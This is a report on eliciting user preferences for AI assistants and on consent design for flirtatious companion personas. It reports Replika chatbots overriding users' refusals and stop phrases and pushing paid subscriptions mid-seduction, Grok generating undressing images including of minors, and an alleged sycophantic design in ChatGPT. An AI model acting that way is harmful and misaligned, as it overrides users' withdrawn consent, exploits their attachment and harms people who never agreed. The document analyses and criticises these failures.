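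If the company takes the middle answer instead, the result is 4 whether she says 6 or 10, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But this rule also ignores sincere differences in how much people want something. If the five ideals are 4, 4, 4, 10 and 10, the middle answer is still 4, and two users get an assistant far from what they want.

Training on human feedback involves a similar compromise, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as a trade-off between rewarding honest reports and producing a good final model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two methods for learning from people with diverse preferences can be manipulated. With one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case leave an assistant with almost none of the value it could have had. The proof doesn't show how often raters try this or how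 much damage they usually do.

Charging raters could also discourage manipulation. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes charges that make honest reporting each rater's best strategy, whatever the others do. According to the paper, most training systems impose no such charges. A company might build them into contracts with professional raters, but users who give unpaid thumbs-up ratings would probably not agree to pay for doing so.

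Raters sometimes try to steer a model for unselfish reasons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, cites experiments in which people changed their answers when they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it better norms. A rater might enjoy a flirtatious reply but mark it down because she doesn't want the assistant to talk to teenagers like that. Asking her separately whether she enjoyed the reply and whether the assistant should talk to other users that way would let her express both views.

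### Helping people express what they want

Even an honest, careful user may struggle to put a preference on a scale, because they may not know what "7 out of 10 for playfulness" would sound like. Concrete examples often help, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that comparing two replies can be more direct than answering questions about abstract preferences. In the PRISM data, users' requests about length were likewise more informative about their ratings of long replies than sliders for general qualities were.

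Asking people to rate examples, a technique known as anchoring vignettes, can also show how they use a scale. Suppose Ana and Ben both say they want a playfulness of 6. They then rate the same sample reply, and Ana gives it a 4 while Ben gives it an 8. Ana apparently wants something more playful than the sample, and Ben something less playful. This assumes that both noticed the same things in the sample. People may also dislike a particular joke or voice in an example rather than its style, so a company needs several examples of each style.

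Another approach is to change how people turn their values into choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three studies in which people compared routes in a simple delivery game. Participants first learned how many points each event in the game was worth, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value. Participants could then judge a route by the points it had collected so far, or by how close it came to the best available decisions. A detour to pick up a coin might make a route look better by the first standard but worse by the second.

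The first study showed people the relevant figure for each path. The second taught them to apply one of the two standards, and the third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards good decisions |
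| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then gave them a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

In the follow-up that used a different game, people may have been too tired to apply the harder standard. In another follow-up, which added chance events, neither new question significantly shifted people towards the standard it was meant to encourage, and one moved them towards the other standard.

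Reward models trained on the altered choices usually, but not always, performed better. When people had trained in the same game, the models improved if those people had learned to judge decisions but got worse if they had learned to add up points. All these results need repeating with more people. The statistical tests compared individual choices, but only nine or ten people made all the choices in most groups, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are.

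A company applying this approach to assistants would ask users "Which reply would help you decide well?" when it wants ratings of advice, and "Which reply did you enjoy?" when it wants ratings of style. Ana could then praise a reply's warmth without endorsing its assessment of her plan.

Training raters to follow a standard is riskier with assistants than in the game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people expressed their values without changing the values, which they could hold fixed because they had supplied them. A company that trains Ana to ignore warmth when rating replies didn't supply her values, so it may teach her to leave out something she cares about. The company could check by training one assistant on her ratings from before she was taught this and another on her ratings from afterward, then letting her choose between them without knowing which is which.

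### Giving people information before asking again

None of these methods helps someone who doesn't know enough to have a view. Offering a "don't know" option helps somewhat. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding one to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically, which suggests that many people otherwise guess. But the option also lets people avoid thinking about the question, and the company still doesn't learn what they would think if they knew more.

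Informed re-asking is a way to reduce distortion caused by missing information. Researchers record people's answers, give them relevant facts, and ask the same question again. When Liang and colleagues did this with shoppers, ratings of one assistant fell by about a point out of five once buyers knew whether the product met their needs. Those facts were simple and concerned each person's own purchase. A company asking users about a flirtatious persona would have less certain information about its effects, and would have to decide which facts to include.

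A company also needs a comparison group, because answers can change without new information. Suppose support for a flirtatious persona falls from 40% to 25% among people who read a briefing, and from 40% to 36% among people who answer twice without reading it. The briefing then accounts for 11 points of the 15-point fall.

Some of those 11 points may reflect politeness, since people who have just read about the risks of dependence can guess which answer looks responsible. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a remedy: contact the same people later with a seemingly unrelated survey. This removes the link between the briefing and the question, but some people drop out, and the researchers have to mislead those who stay.

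Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, adds discussion to a survey. A random sample of people answer the survey, read balanced materials, talk in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey again. The discussion can raise considerations that no participant would have thought of alone, such as how a teenager or a jealous partner might react to the persona.

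Deliberation is expensive, so samples are usually small. It also depends on fair briefings and on moderators who stop confident speakers from dominating. On a sexual topic, people who would admit to a wish in private may argue against it in front of strangers. Deliberation therefore suits questions about what a company should offer everyone better than questions about what Ana wants for herself. Its results also describe what people think after a weekend of study, which may differ greatly from what ordinary users think when they see the setting.

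### Finding out whether users want a flirtatious female persona

Suppose a company is considering a female persona that flirts with users. It could recruit 6,000 adults, including some who have stopped using its assistant, and proceed in this order:

1. Ask an open question, such as "What would you change about how your assistant talks to you?", before anything has mentioned gender or flirting.
2. Have each person try one persona, chosen at random, after a warning that some are flirtatious and a chance to skip. The persona is female or male, and flirtatious or only friendly, with several voices and scripts for each type.
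3. Ask whether people would switch on a flirtatious female persona for themselves. A random 4,500 answer with the die and the other 1,500 answer directly. People using the die also answer a harmless question whose true rate the company knows, such as whether they changed their assistant's voice last month.
4. Ask directly, with a "don't know" option, whether other adults should be able to use the persona and whether it should be the default.
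5. Give a random half a short, balanced briefing, then ask everybody the question from step 3 again by the same method.
6. Invite people to a four-week trial, telling them that chance will decide whether they get the flirtatious version or the friendly one. At the end, ask how much they like it, how much they would miss it, how they have been feeling and how much time they spend with friends.

The open question comes first because every later step reveals the subject. The private question comes before the policy questions so that people don't shape their own wishes to fit a principle they have just stated. The trial comes last because a month with the persona may change what people want.

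The company should first test the die, the briefing and the instructions on a few hundred of its own users. Randomised response comes from survey research on subjects such as tax and hunting, and people may behave differently when the company asking the question also stores their conversations. The trial is better supported, because Kirk and colleagues have already run one of the same length with people talking to AI models.

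The second step would show whether a persona's gender changes how people rate flirtation. Suppose people rate the friendly female persona 4.8 out of 7 and the flirtatious one 4.4, and rate the friendly male persona 4.6 and the flirtatious one 4.2. Flirtation lowers the average rating by 0.4 for both genders, so these averages give no reason to pair it with a woman's voice. A minority may still strongly prefer a flirtatious female persona, and the company could check for this in the spread of the ratings.

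In the third step, suppose 8% say yes directly and the die method gives an estimate of 20%. With these sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 10 to 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Shame is a plausible explanation if the die method was also accurate on the harmless question. If the company knows that 12% of users changed their voice and the die method gives 25%, confusion could explain much of the gap.

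| Pattern of answers | Decision it would justify |
| --- | --- |
| Almost nobody wants the persona, whether asked directly or with the die, and few join the trial | Don't build it |
| A minority want it privately, still want it after the briefing, and do as well in the trial as people with the friendly version | Offer it to adults, switched off by default |
| People who want flirtation want it about equally from male and female personas | Offer the style separately from gender |
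| Compared with people who got the friendly version, those with the flirtatious one come to miss it more while liking it less, or see less of their friends | Redesign it and test again, or drop it |
| The die gives a wrong answer to the harmless question | Set the private figures aside, simplify the method and repeat it |

Some objections to the persona hold however much users want or enjoy it. For example, it would count against the persona if people became ruder to women after a month with it. The company could test for this by having people in both groups of the trial respond to the same messages from male and female colleagues.

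None of the patterns in the table would justify making the flirtatious persona the default. Users who want it can switch it on in a few seconds, but making it the default would expose everyone else to sexual attention they never asked for. If that unwanted attention is ten times as bad as having to find the setting, the flirtatious default does less harm overall only when more than about 91% of users want it.

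## Asking for consent and keeping it valid

Suppose the company builds the persona and leaves it off by default. Ana finds the setting, which reads "Flirty: your companion may tease and compliment you", and switches it on. She enjoys it for a week. On the eighth day, the companion starts a role-play in which its character locks a door and tells Ana's character that she has no say in what happens next.

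Ana might ask for a coercive scene and enjoy it, like the people who choose gangsters as fictional boyfriends, so the coercion in the story isn't itself the problem. But she agreed to teasing and compliments, and the company needs to know whether that agreement covers coercion.

### Five conditions and one opt-in

*Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) applies affirmative consent, a standard feminists developed to prevent sexual assault, to social platforms. The earlier slogan "no means no" left women responsible for refusing, which is hard to do under pressure. Affirmative consent makes "no" the default, so silence isn't agreement, and whoever wants to go ahead has to ask. Antioch College in the United States adopted this rule in 1991. The paper requires consent to be voluntary, informed, specific, revertible (open to withdrawal at any time) and unburdensome.

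European law has similar conditions for the use of personal data. If a company relies on consent to store Ana's flirtatious messages, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires it to be able to demonstrate that she consented. Article 4(11) defines consent and Article 7 adds conditions. ISW Legal's *Article 7 Conditions for consent* summarises the standard as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous consent. These articles are a useful comparison, though they don't govern what a companion may write to Ana.

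Ana's consent is voluntary if she was free to withhold it. Her opt-in to flirtation meets this test if the rest of the product works just as well without it. The GDPR, whose text Algolia reproduces, similarly gives great weight to whether a company made its service depend on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. Im and colleagues also require enthusiasm, meaning a strong desire to take part. This requirement is too strict for consent in general, since people validly agree to dental work they dread. It suits flirtation better, because someone who doesn't want an assistant to flirt with her has little other reason to agree to it.

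Ana's consent is informed only if she knows what she is agreeing to, and the label mentioned only teasing and compliments. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) point out in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* that users may not realise how much sexual content a companion can produce or how likely it is to initiate it. The company may not know either, because a model's replies vary. It could find out by running the persona through thousands of simulated conversations before release, and then tell users how often it escalated.

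The eighth-day scene most clearly breaks the requirement that consent be specific. Agreeing to flirt doesn't imply agreeing to role-play, or from there to a story about coercion. Critics of affirmative consent object that nobody can ask before every step, and a companion that asked permission for each compliment would be tiresome. A workable rule is to ask again when many people who accepted the last step would refuse the next one.

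Ana must also be able to change her mind. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the law firm Bird & Bird advises companies to let people withdraw at least through the same medium they used to agree. If Ana switched flirtation on with one tap, the company can't make her email customer support to switch it off. Withdrawal isn't retroactive, so it would end the flirting without making the previous week's compliments a violation.

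Consent is unburdensome when refusing isn't so hard that people give in. Ana's consent would fail this test if switching off the flirtation erased the companion's memory of her, or if the companion asked her again every evening after she had said no.

Im and colleagues say their framework works best for interactions between people, and they doubt that it explains problems such as misinformation, where a person interacts with an object. An AI companion falls somewhere between the two. It acts towards Ana much as a person would, but the company, rather than the companion, benefits when she says yes.

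### Enjoyment, continued use, ratings and ticked boxes

The company might conclude from its records that Ana didn't mind. When she signed up, she ticked a box accepting "mature themes". She played the scene for forty minutes, gave it a thumbs-up and came back the next day.

She enjoyed the first week, which shows that she liked flirtation. Even if the company guessed correctly that she would enjoy the coercive scene too, it didn't have her permission. Im and colleagues hold that a forced act is non-consensual even if it brings pleasure. The company also applies the same guess to everybody. If 80% of the people who enjoy flirting would enjoy the scene, and the companion starts it with 100,000 of them, 20,000 people get a coercive sexual scene they didn't want.

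Ana's return the next day shows acceptance. But Namvarpour and colleagues argue that people who depend on a companion for emotional support may keep using it despite their discomfort. Attachment also makes continued use harder to interpret, because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew more attached to warm models without becoming better off.

A rating can't count as consent, because consent has to come before the act and a rating comes after it. The user may also have been rating something else, such as a joke halfway through the conversation.

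The ticked box at least came before the scene, but according to ISW Legal, neither pre-ticked boxes nor consent bundled with other matters is valid under the GDPR. GDPR.eu's *Art. 7 GDPR Conditions for consent* requires a consent request in a written declaration to stand apart from other matters and use clear and plain language. Even if Ana ticked the box herself, she agreed only to what the text beside it described, and few people would take "mature themes" to mean that a companion may start a scene of sexual coercion unprompted.

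These records do have a use. Ana's thumbs-up is a good reason to ask her whether she would like darker stories.

### Companions that ignored a refusal

Replika is a companion app made by Luka, with more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 English-language reviews of it, posted from September 2017 to October 2023, from the American Google Play store. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment, and human annotators rejected 240, which left 800.

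Of the 800 complaints, 177 (22.1%) described sexual behaviour that persisted. Some users had told the chatbot "no" or "stop", and one reported that it attempted sex after several refusals. Another had mentioned being in a relationship, and others said only that the advances never ended. Namvarpour and colleagues don't count how many of the 177 users had explicitly refused, so 22.1% is not the share of complaints in which the chatbot ignored an explicit refusal.

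In 85 reviews (10.6%), users described failures of the app's controls. Some of these reviews may also be among the 177. The users had downvoted replies, used stop phrases or chosen a relationship such as friend or mentor. One person picked "brother" so that the chatbot wouldn't flirt, but it flirted anyway. The reviewer whose situation was closest to Ana's had paid for the "Romantic Partner" setting and complained that the chatbot then assaulted them in role-play.

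The ignored downvotes show the problem with treating a refusal as feedback. If most users like the advances, a model trained on everyone's votes will keep making them. Luka's chief executive said that in 2021 the company was using a model fine-tuned on user feedback, and Namvarpour and colleagues cite research suggesting that Replika's main users are young men. A woman who typed "stop" was withdrawing her consent to the advances, and the chatbot should have stopped at once, however other people had voted.

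The reviews can't show how common the problem was. The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but most users never write a review, and unhappy users are more likely to write one. The 22.1% is a share of complaints, not users. The annotators checked the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged but left most of the others unchecked, and the length limit may have removed the most detailed accounts. Nearly 40% of the complaints were too vague to assign to a particular context. Nobody can check what a user wrote before the chatbot's advance, and the reviews don't record age or gender.

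The complaints are better evidence that particular safeguards failed, since dozens of people independently reported controls that didn't work. Their timing also suggests that the product was the cause. Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews that December, when erotic selfies from male avatars were introduced (one sentence in the paper gives December 2023, but its data end before then). Most press coverage came after the peak, so it probably didn't cause the peak. Complaints fell after Luka restricted erotic role-play in response to criticism and Italy's ban on using Italian users' data.

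In 93 reviews (11.6%), users said the chatbot began a romantic or sexual conversation and then offered a paid subscription to continue it. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, whose agreement would not have made the conversations acceptable under any of the designs discussed below.

### ChatGPT's adult mode and age checks

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) gives December 2025 as the original release date. The company delayed the release twice, and in March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely, as the Financial Times first reported. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on how erotic chats and emotional attachment affect people before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

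The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from all three groups. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that employees worried about unhealthy attachments and about exposing minors to sexual content, while investors saw large risks for a small return. Engadget reports that OpenAI also struggled to exclude illegal material and to reverse its models' training to avoid erotica.

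The plan was still on hold in September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. It also described OpenAI's work on systems that estimate a user's age.

Age prediction spares most people from showing identity documents, but it makes mistakes in both directions. If an assistant has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, a system that recognises 90% of the minors and 95% of the adults will treat 1 million minors as adults and 4.5 million adults as minors. A stricter setting might recognise 98% of the minors but only 80% of the adults, which would let 200,000 minors through and misclassify 18 million adults. These rates are invented, but any system that predicts age imperfectly has to make this trade-off.

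Adults whom the system misclassifies as minors could prove their age with a document, but this would link their legal identity to an interest in erotica. The company can limit this by checking only people who ask for adult content, and by using an outside service that confirms a user is over 18 without passing on their name. None of these checks can show who is typing when a family shares a tablet. Proof of age also shows only that a user is able to consent, so the company still has to ask for consent.

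In August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would also try to use age estimates to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Correctly identifying teenagers doesn't guarantee their safety. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

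### Ways of asking and of stopping

Jathan Sadowski and Yolande Strengers argue that technology companies should stop relying on a single yes or no at sign-up. *How sexual consent can help us design better technology* (Nickels, 2021) summarises their alternative, an open dialogue modelled on the practices of people who engage in bondage and sadomasochism. These communities have long experience of agreeing in advance to scenes that look coercive, which is Ana's situation.

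Applied to her companion, this approach and related proposals could lead to the following designs.

| Design | What Ana would experience | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off by default | No flirtation until she switches it on | Some people who would like it never find it |
| Separate permissions | One switch each for compliments, explicit scenes and coercive stories | More settings, and a record of her sexual tastes |
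| Check-in before escalation | A question, out of character, before a scene changes in kind | Interrupted stories |
| Stop word | One word or button that ends any scene | Occasional false alarms |
| Easy withdrawal | An off switch inside the conversation | Settings she may have to enter again |
| Cooling-off period | A day's wait before coercive stories become available | Delay for people who are already sure |
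| Renewed consent | Permissions that lapse when the model changes substantially | More questions after updates |

Neither Im and colleagues nor Namvarpour and colleagues tested such designs on users, so the case for these designs rests mostly on reasoning and on what went wrong without them.

The "yes-no-maybe" lists described in Pinko's *After Consent* are a model for asking for separate permissions. Before a scene, partners go through a spreadsheet of often dozens of activities and mark each one. In the strictest version, anything they haven't marked yes is ruled out. A company could use the "maybe" column for things the companion may suggest but not start. Dozens of rows would overwhelm most users, and Im and colleagues warn that too many options make consent burdensome. Three or four broad categories, with a longer list for those who want it, would be a reasonable compromise.

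How often to check in depends on how likely the next step is to be unwelcome. Let u be the share of escalations that people don't want, and r the share of people who read a question before answering it. In 100 escalations, a check-in prevents 100 × u × r unwanted scenes and interrupts 100 × (1 − u) wanted ones. It does more good than harm if an unwanted scene is worse than an interruption by a factor of more than

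(1 − u) / (u × r)

If everyone reads the question, the factor is 19 when 5% of escalations are unwelcome, but only 1.5 for a coercive scene that 40% of people don't want. If people have seen so many questions that half of them tap "yes" without reading, the 19 rises to 38. Frequent check-ins before trivial steps therefore make the important ones less effective. Im and colleagues similarly propose that the complexity of asking should be proportional to the risk, as when a computer asks for confirmation before deleting files.

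A stop word must work every time. If a model recognises 95% of refusals and Ana refuses 20 times in a year, the chance that it overrides her at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it recognises 99.9%, the chance is 2%. Ordinary software that ends the scene when it detects a fixed word is more dependable than a model that has to interpret the word. The word should be one that characters are unlikely to say, because "stop" also occurs in sentences like "stop the car". A frightened or upset person may forget the word, so the companion should still treat an ambiguous "no" as a refusal and ask what the user meant.

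Namvarpour and colleagues also propose a traffic-light display to show how comfortable a user is, and aftercare (emotional support after an intense scene). Aftercare needs caution in a commercial product, because a companion that comforts Ana after upsetting her may deepen her attachment. A plain message outside the role-play, with an off switch, would carry less risk.

A cooling-off period separates Ana's decision from the mood in which she made it. She can ask for coercive stories at midnight, in the middle of a scene, but the company asks her to confirm the next day on a settings page where no character is speaking to her. Turning them off should take effect immediately, because having to wait for an unwanted story to end could harm her a lot, while waiting for one to start is a minor inconvenience.

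Replika's history shows why permissions should lapse after major changes. The company switched language models and then added erotic selfies. People who had agreed to a romantic companion before those updates had agreed to a different product, and in 20 reviews longer-standing users said they preferred the earlier version. Since a company can't ask again after every small fix, it could run the old and new models on the same test conversations and ask users to renew their permission only if sexual or coercive content had become noticeably more common or more intense.

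All of this creates records, because a company has to know what Ana permitted and may have to prove it under the GDPR. The die that protected her survey answers can't protect her here, since the company must be able to connect a permission to her account. But it can limit what it records. For instance, it can store that she allowed "coercive stories" on a certain date without storing the conversation that led her to ask, and it can keep her detailed list of activities on her own device.

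*Challenges of Designing Consent* (Nguyen and Ruberg, 2020) studies three video games with different models of consent and treats consent as a design challenge that requires attention to culture. Im and colleagues draw on this work to warn against expecting software to solve the problem completely. Software can record that a user agreed without detecting that a jealous partner was standing behind her and telling her which box to tick.

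### People who have agreed to nothing

Ana can consent only for herself. If she uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a sexual image of him, her consent may meet all five conditions, but he hasn't agreed to anything. Something like this happened on a large scale in early 2026 with Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) reports that users flooded the social network X with undressing images created by Grok, including some of minors. Musk and xAI faced threats of legal action, some regions imposed bans, and xAI made changes. Better evidence of what those users wanted would not have changed whether Grok should have made the images.

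Someone who willingly posed for a holiday photograph and posted it has not agreed to a sexual version of it. Similarly, Im and colleagues note that when former partners publish intimate photographs, consenting to a photograph, or to sharing it with a partner, doesn't mean consenting to its publication.

A required checkbox saying "I have this person's permission" would record only the user's claim, and the people the rule is meant to stop would be the most willing to tick it falsely. It would be more reliable to ask the colleague to confirm, from his own verified account, that he consents to a stated kind of image. Even then, he would find it hard to withdraw his consent once others had saved copies, which is a reason to refuse sexual images of real people altogether.

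Text is less clear-cut. If Ana asks for a romantic story about her colleague and shows it to nobody, she does little more than she could in her imagination. But the company now holds a sexual text about a named man who doesn't know it exists, and Ana could easily forward it. An assistant could offer to write the story about an invented character, which would give her most of what she asked for without involving him.

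Children can't give valid consent to sexual material, and no adult can give it for them. OpenAI blocks requests for child sexual abuse material, and its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced measures to interrupt such behaviour and direct people to help. Users who try to generate this material will see a warning and lose access to their accounts for 24 hours, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

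### Refusing an adult who sincerely asks

Suppose Ana reads the description of coercive stories about fictional characters, waits a day and confirms that she wants them. Her consent permits the company to write them but doesn't oblige it to, just as a willing reader doesn't oblige a novelist to write erotica. OpenAI could have shelved its adult mode because the returns looked small, without implying anything about its users' judgement. Refusing is paternalistic when the company does it for the user's own good.

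In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the bridge is risky and wants to cross anyway, the decision is his. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that aren't properly voluntary or informed, from hard paternalism, which overrides voluntary, informed choices. Making Ana wait a day is soft paternalism, but permanently refusing her for her own protection after she has met every condition is hard paternalism.

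The case for writing the stories is that they are private fiction and Ana knows better than the company what they mean to her. Users of role-play services evidently want sexual content, and the Reddit user who replayed traumatic situations considered it part of recovering. It is also easy to take doubts about voluntariness too far. Many users of companions are lonely, but if loneliness invalidated consent, lonely people would lose choices that everyone else keeps. A company that considered them incapable of agreeing to a romance would also have trouble justifying its decision to accept their subscriptions.

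Companies aren't neutral judges of what is good for users, either. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that ChatGPT's teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults because they are profitable. The teen version doesn't establish that motive, since a restriction that suits a fourteen-year-old may reasonably annoy an adult. But Elgan's complaint supports giving adults more choice. For example, the teen version isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and adults should be able to choose the same restriction.

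The case for refusing rests partly on the product's influence over the person asking. Ana may request darker stories because the companion has been hinting at them, or agree to them because she doesn't want to disappoint it. The Replika reviewers who met a paywall in the middle of a seduction were using a product that profited from this kind of influence. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design wins users' trust and then reinforces delusions. The courts have not yet tested these claims, but the alleged mechanism could affect a request for sexual content as easily as a belief.

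The other reason for refusing is lack of information. If the effects of months of erotic conversation with an AI are unknown, as OpenAI's call for research implies, Ana can't be told what they are. She may still be able to consent, since volunteers in drug trials validly accept unknown risks, provided that researchers tell them what is unknown, watch for harm and let them leave. A company could offer an adult mode on similar terms, though this would be more demanding than launching it as an ordinary feature.

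Most of these doubts are reasons to improve the conditions under which Ana consents before refusing her request. If the companion's hints are the problem, the company can stop it from suggesting darker content and ask about such content only on the settings page. If Ana's tastes may be adaptive preferences, it can show her alternatives. Im and colleagues would limit a person's choices only where an important social value outweighs them, and even then would respect her consent as far as possible. The case for refusal is stronger if these measures fail, for example if Ana keeps switching the stories off in the morning and on again at night and says she wishes she couldn't. The company also has good reason to refuse if it can't keep children out, though refusing in order to protect them isn't paternalism towards Ana.

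Wrongly assuming Ana's agreement is also a more serious mistake than wrongly refusing her. She would get a scene of sexual coercion that she never asked for, whereas a refusal would deny her a story that she can probably find elsewhere, perhaps on a less careful service. The company should therefore stop the scene if it doubts that she has agreed. Once she clearly has, doubt about whether the stories are good for her is a much weaker reason to stop.

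Withdrawing a feature that people rely on requires more care than declining to launch it. When Luka restricted erotic role-play, complaints of harassment fell, but Namvarpour and colleagues also cite research in which changes to a companion's behaviour distressed its users. A company that withdraws a feature can announce the date in advance, refund people who paid for it and let them keep their conversations.
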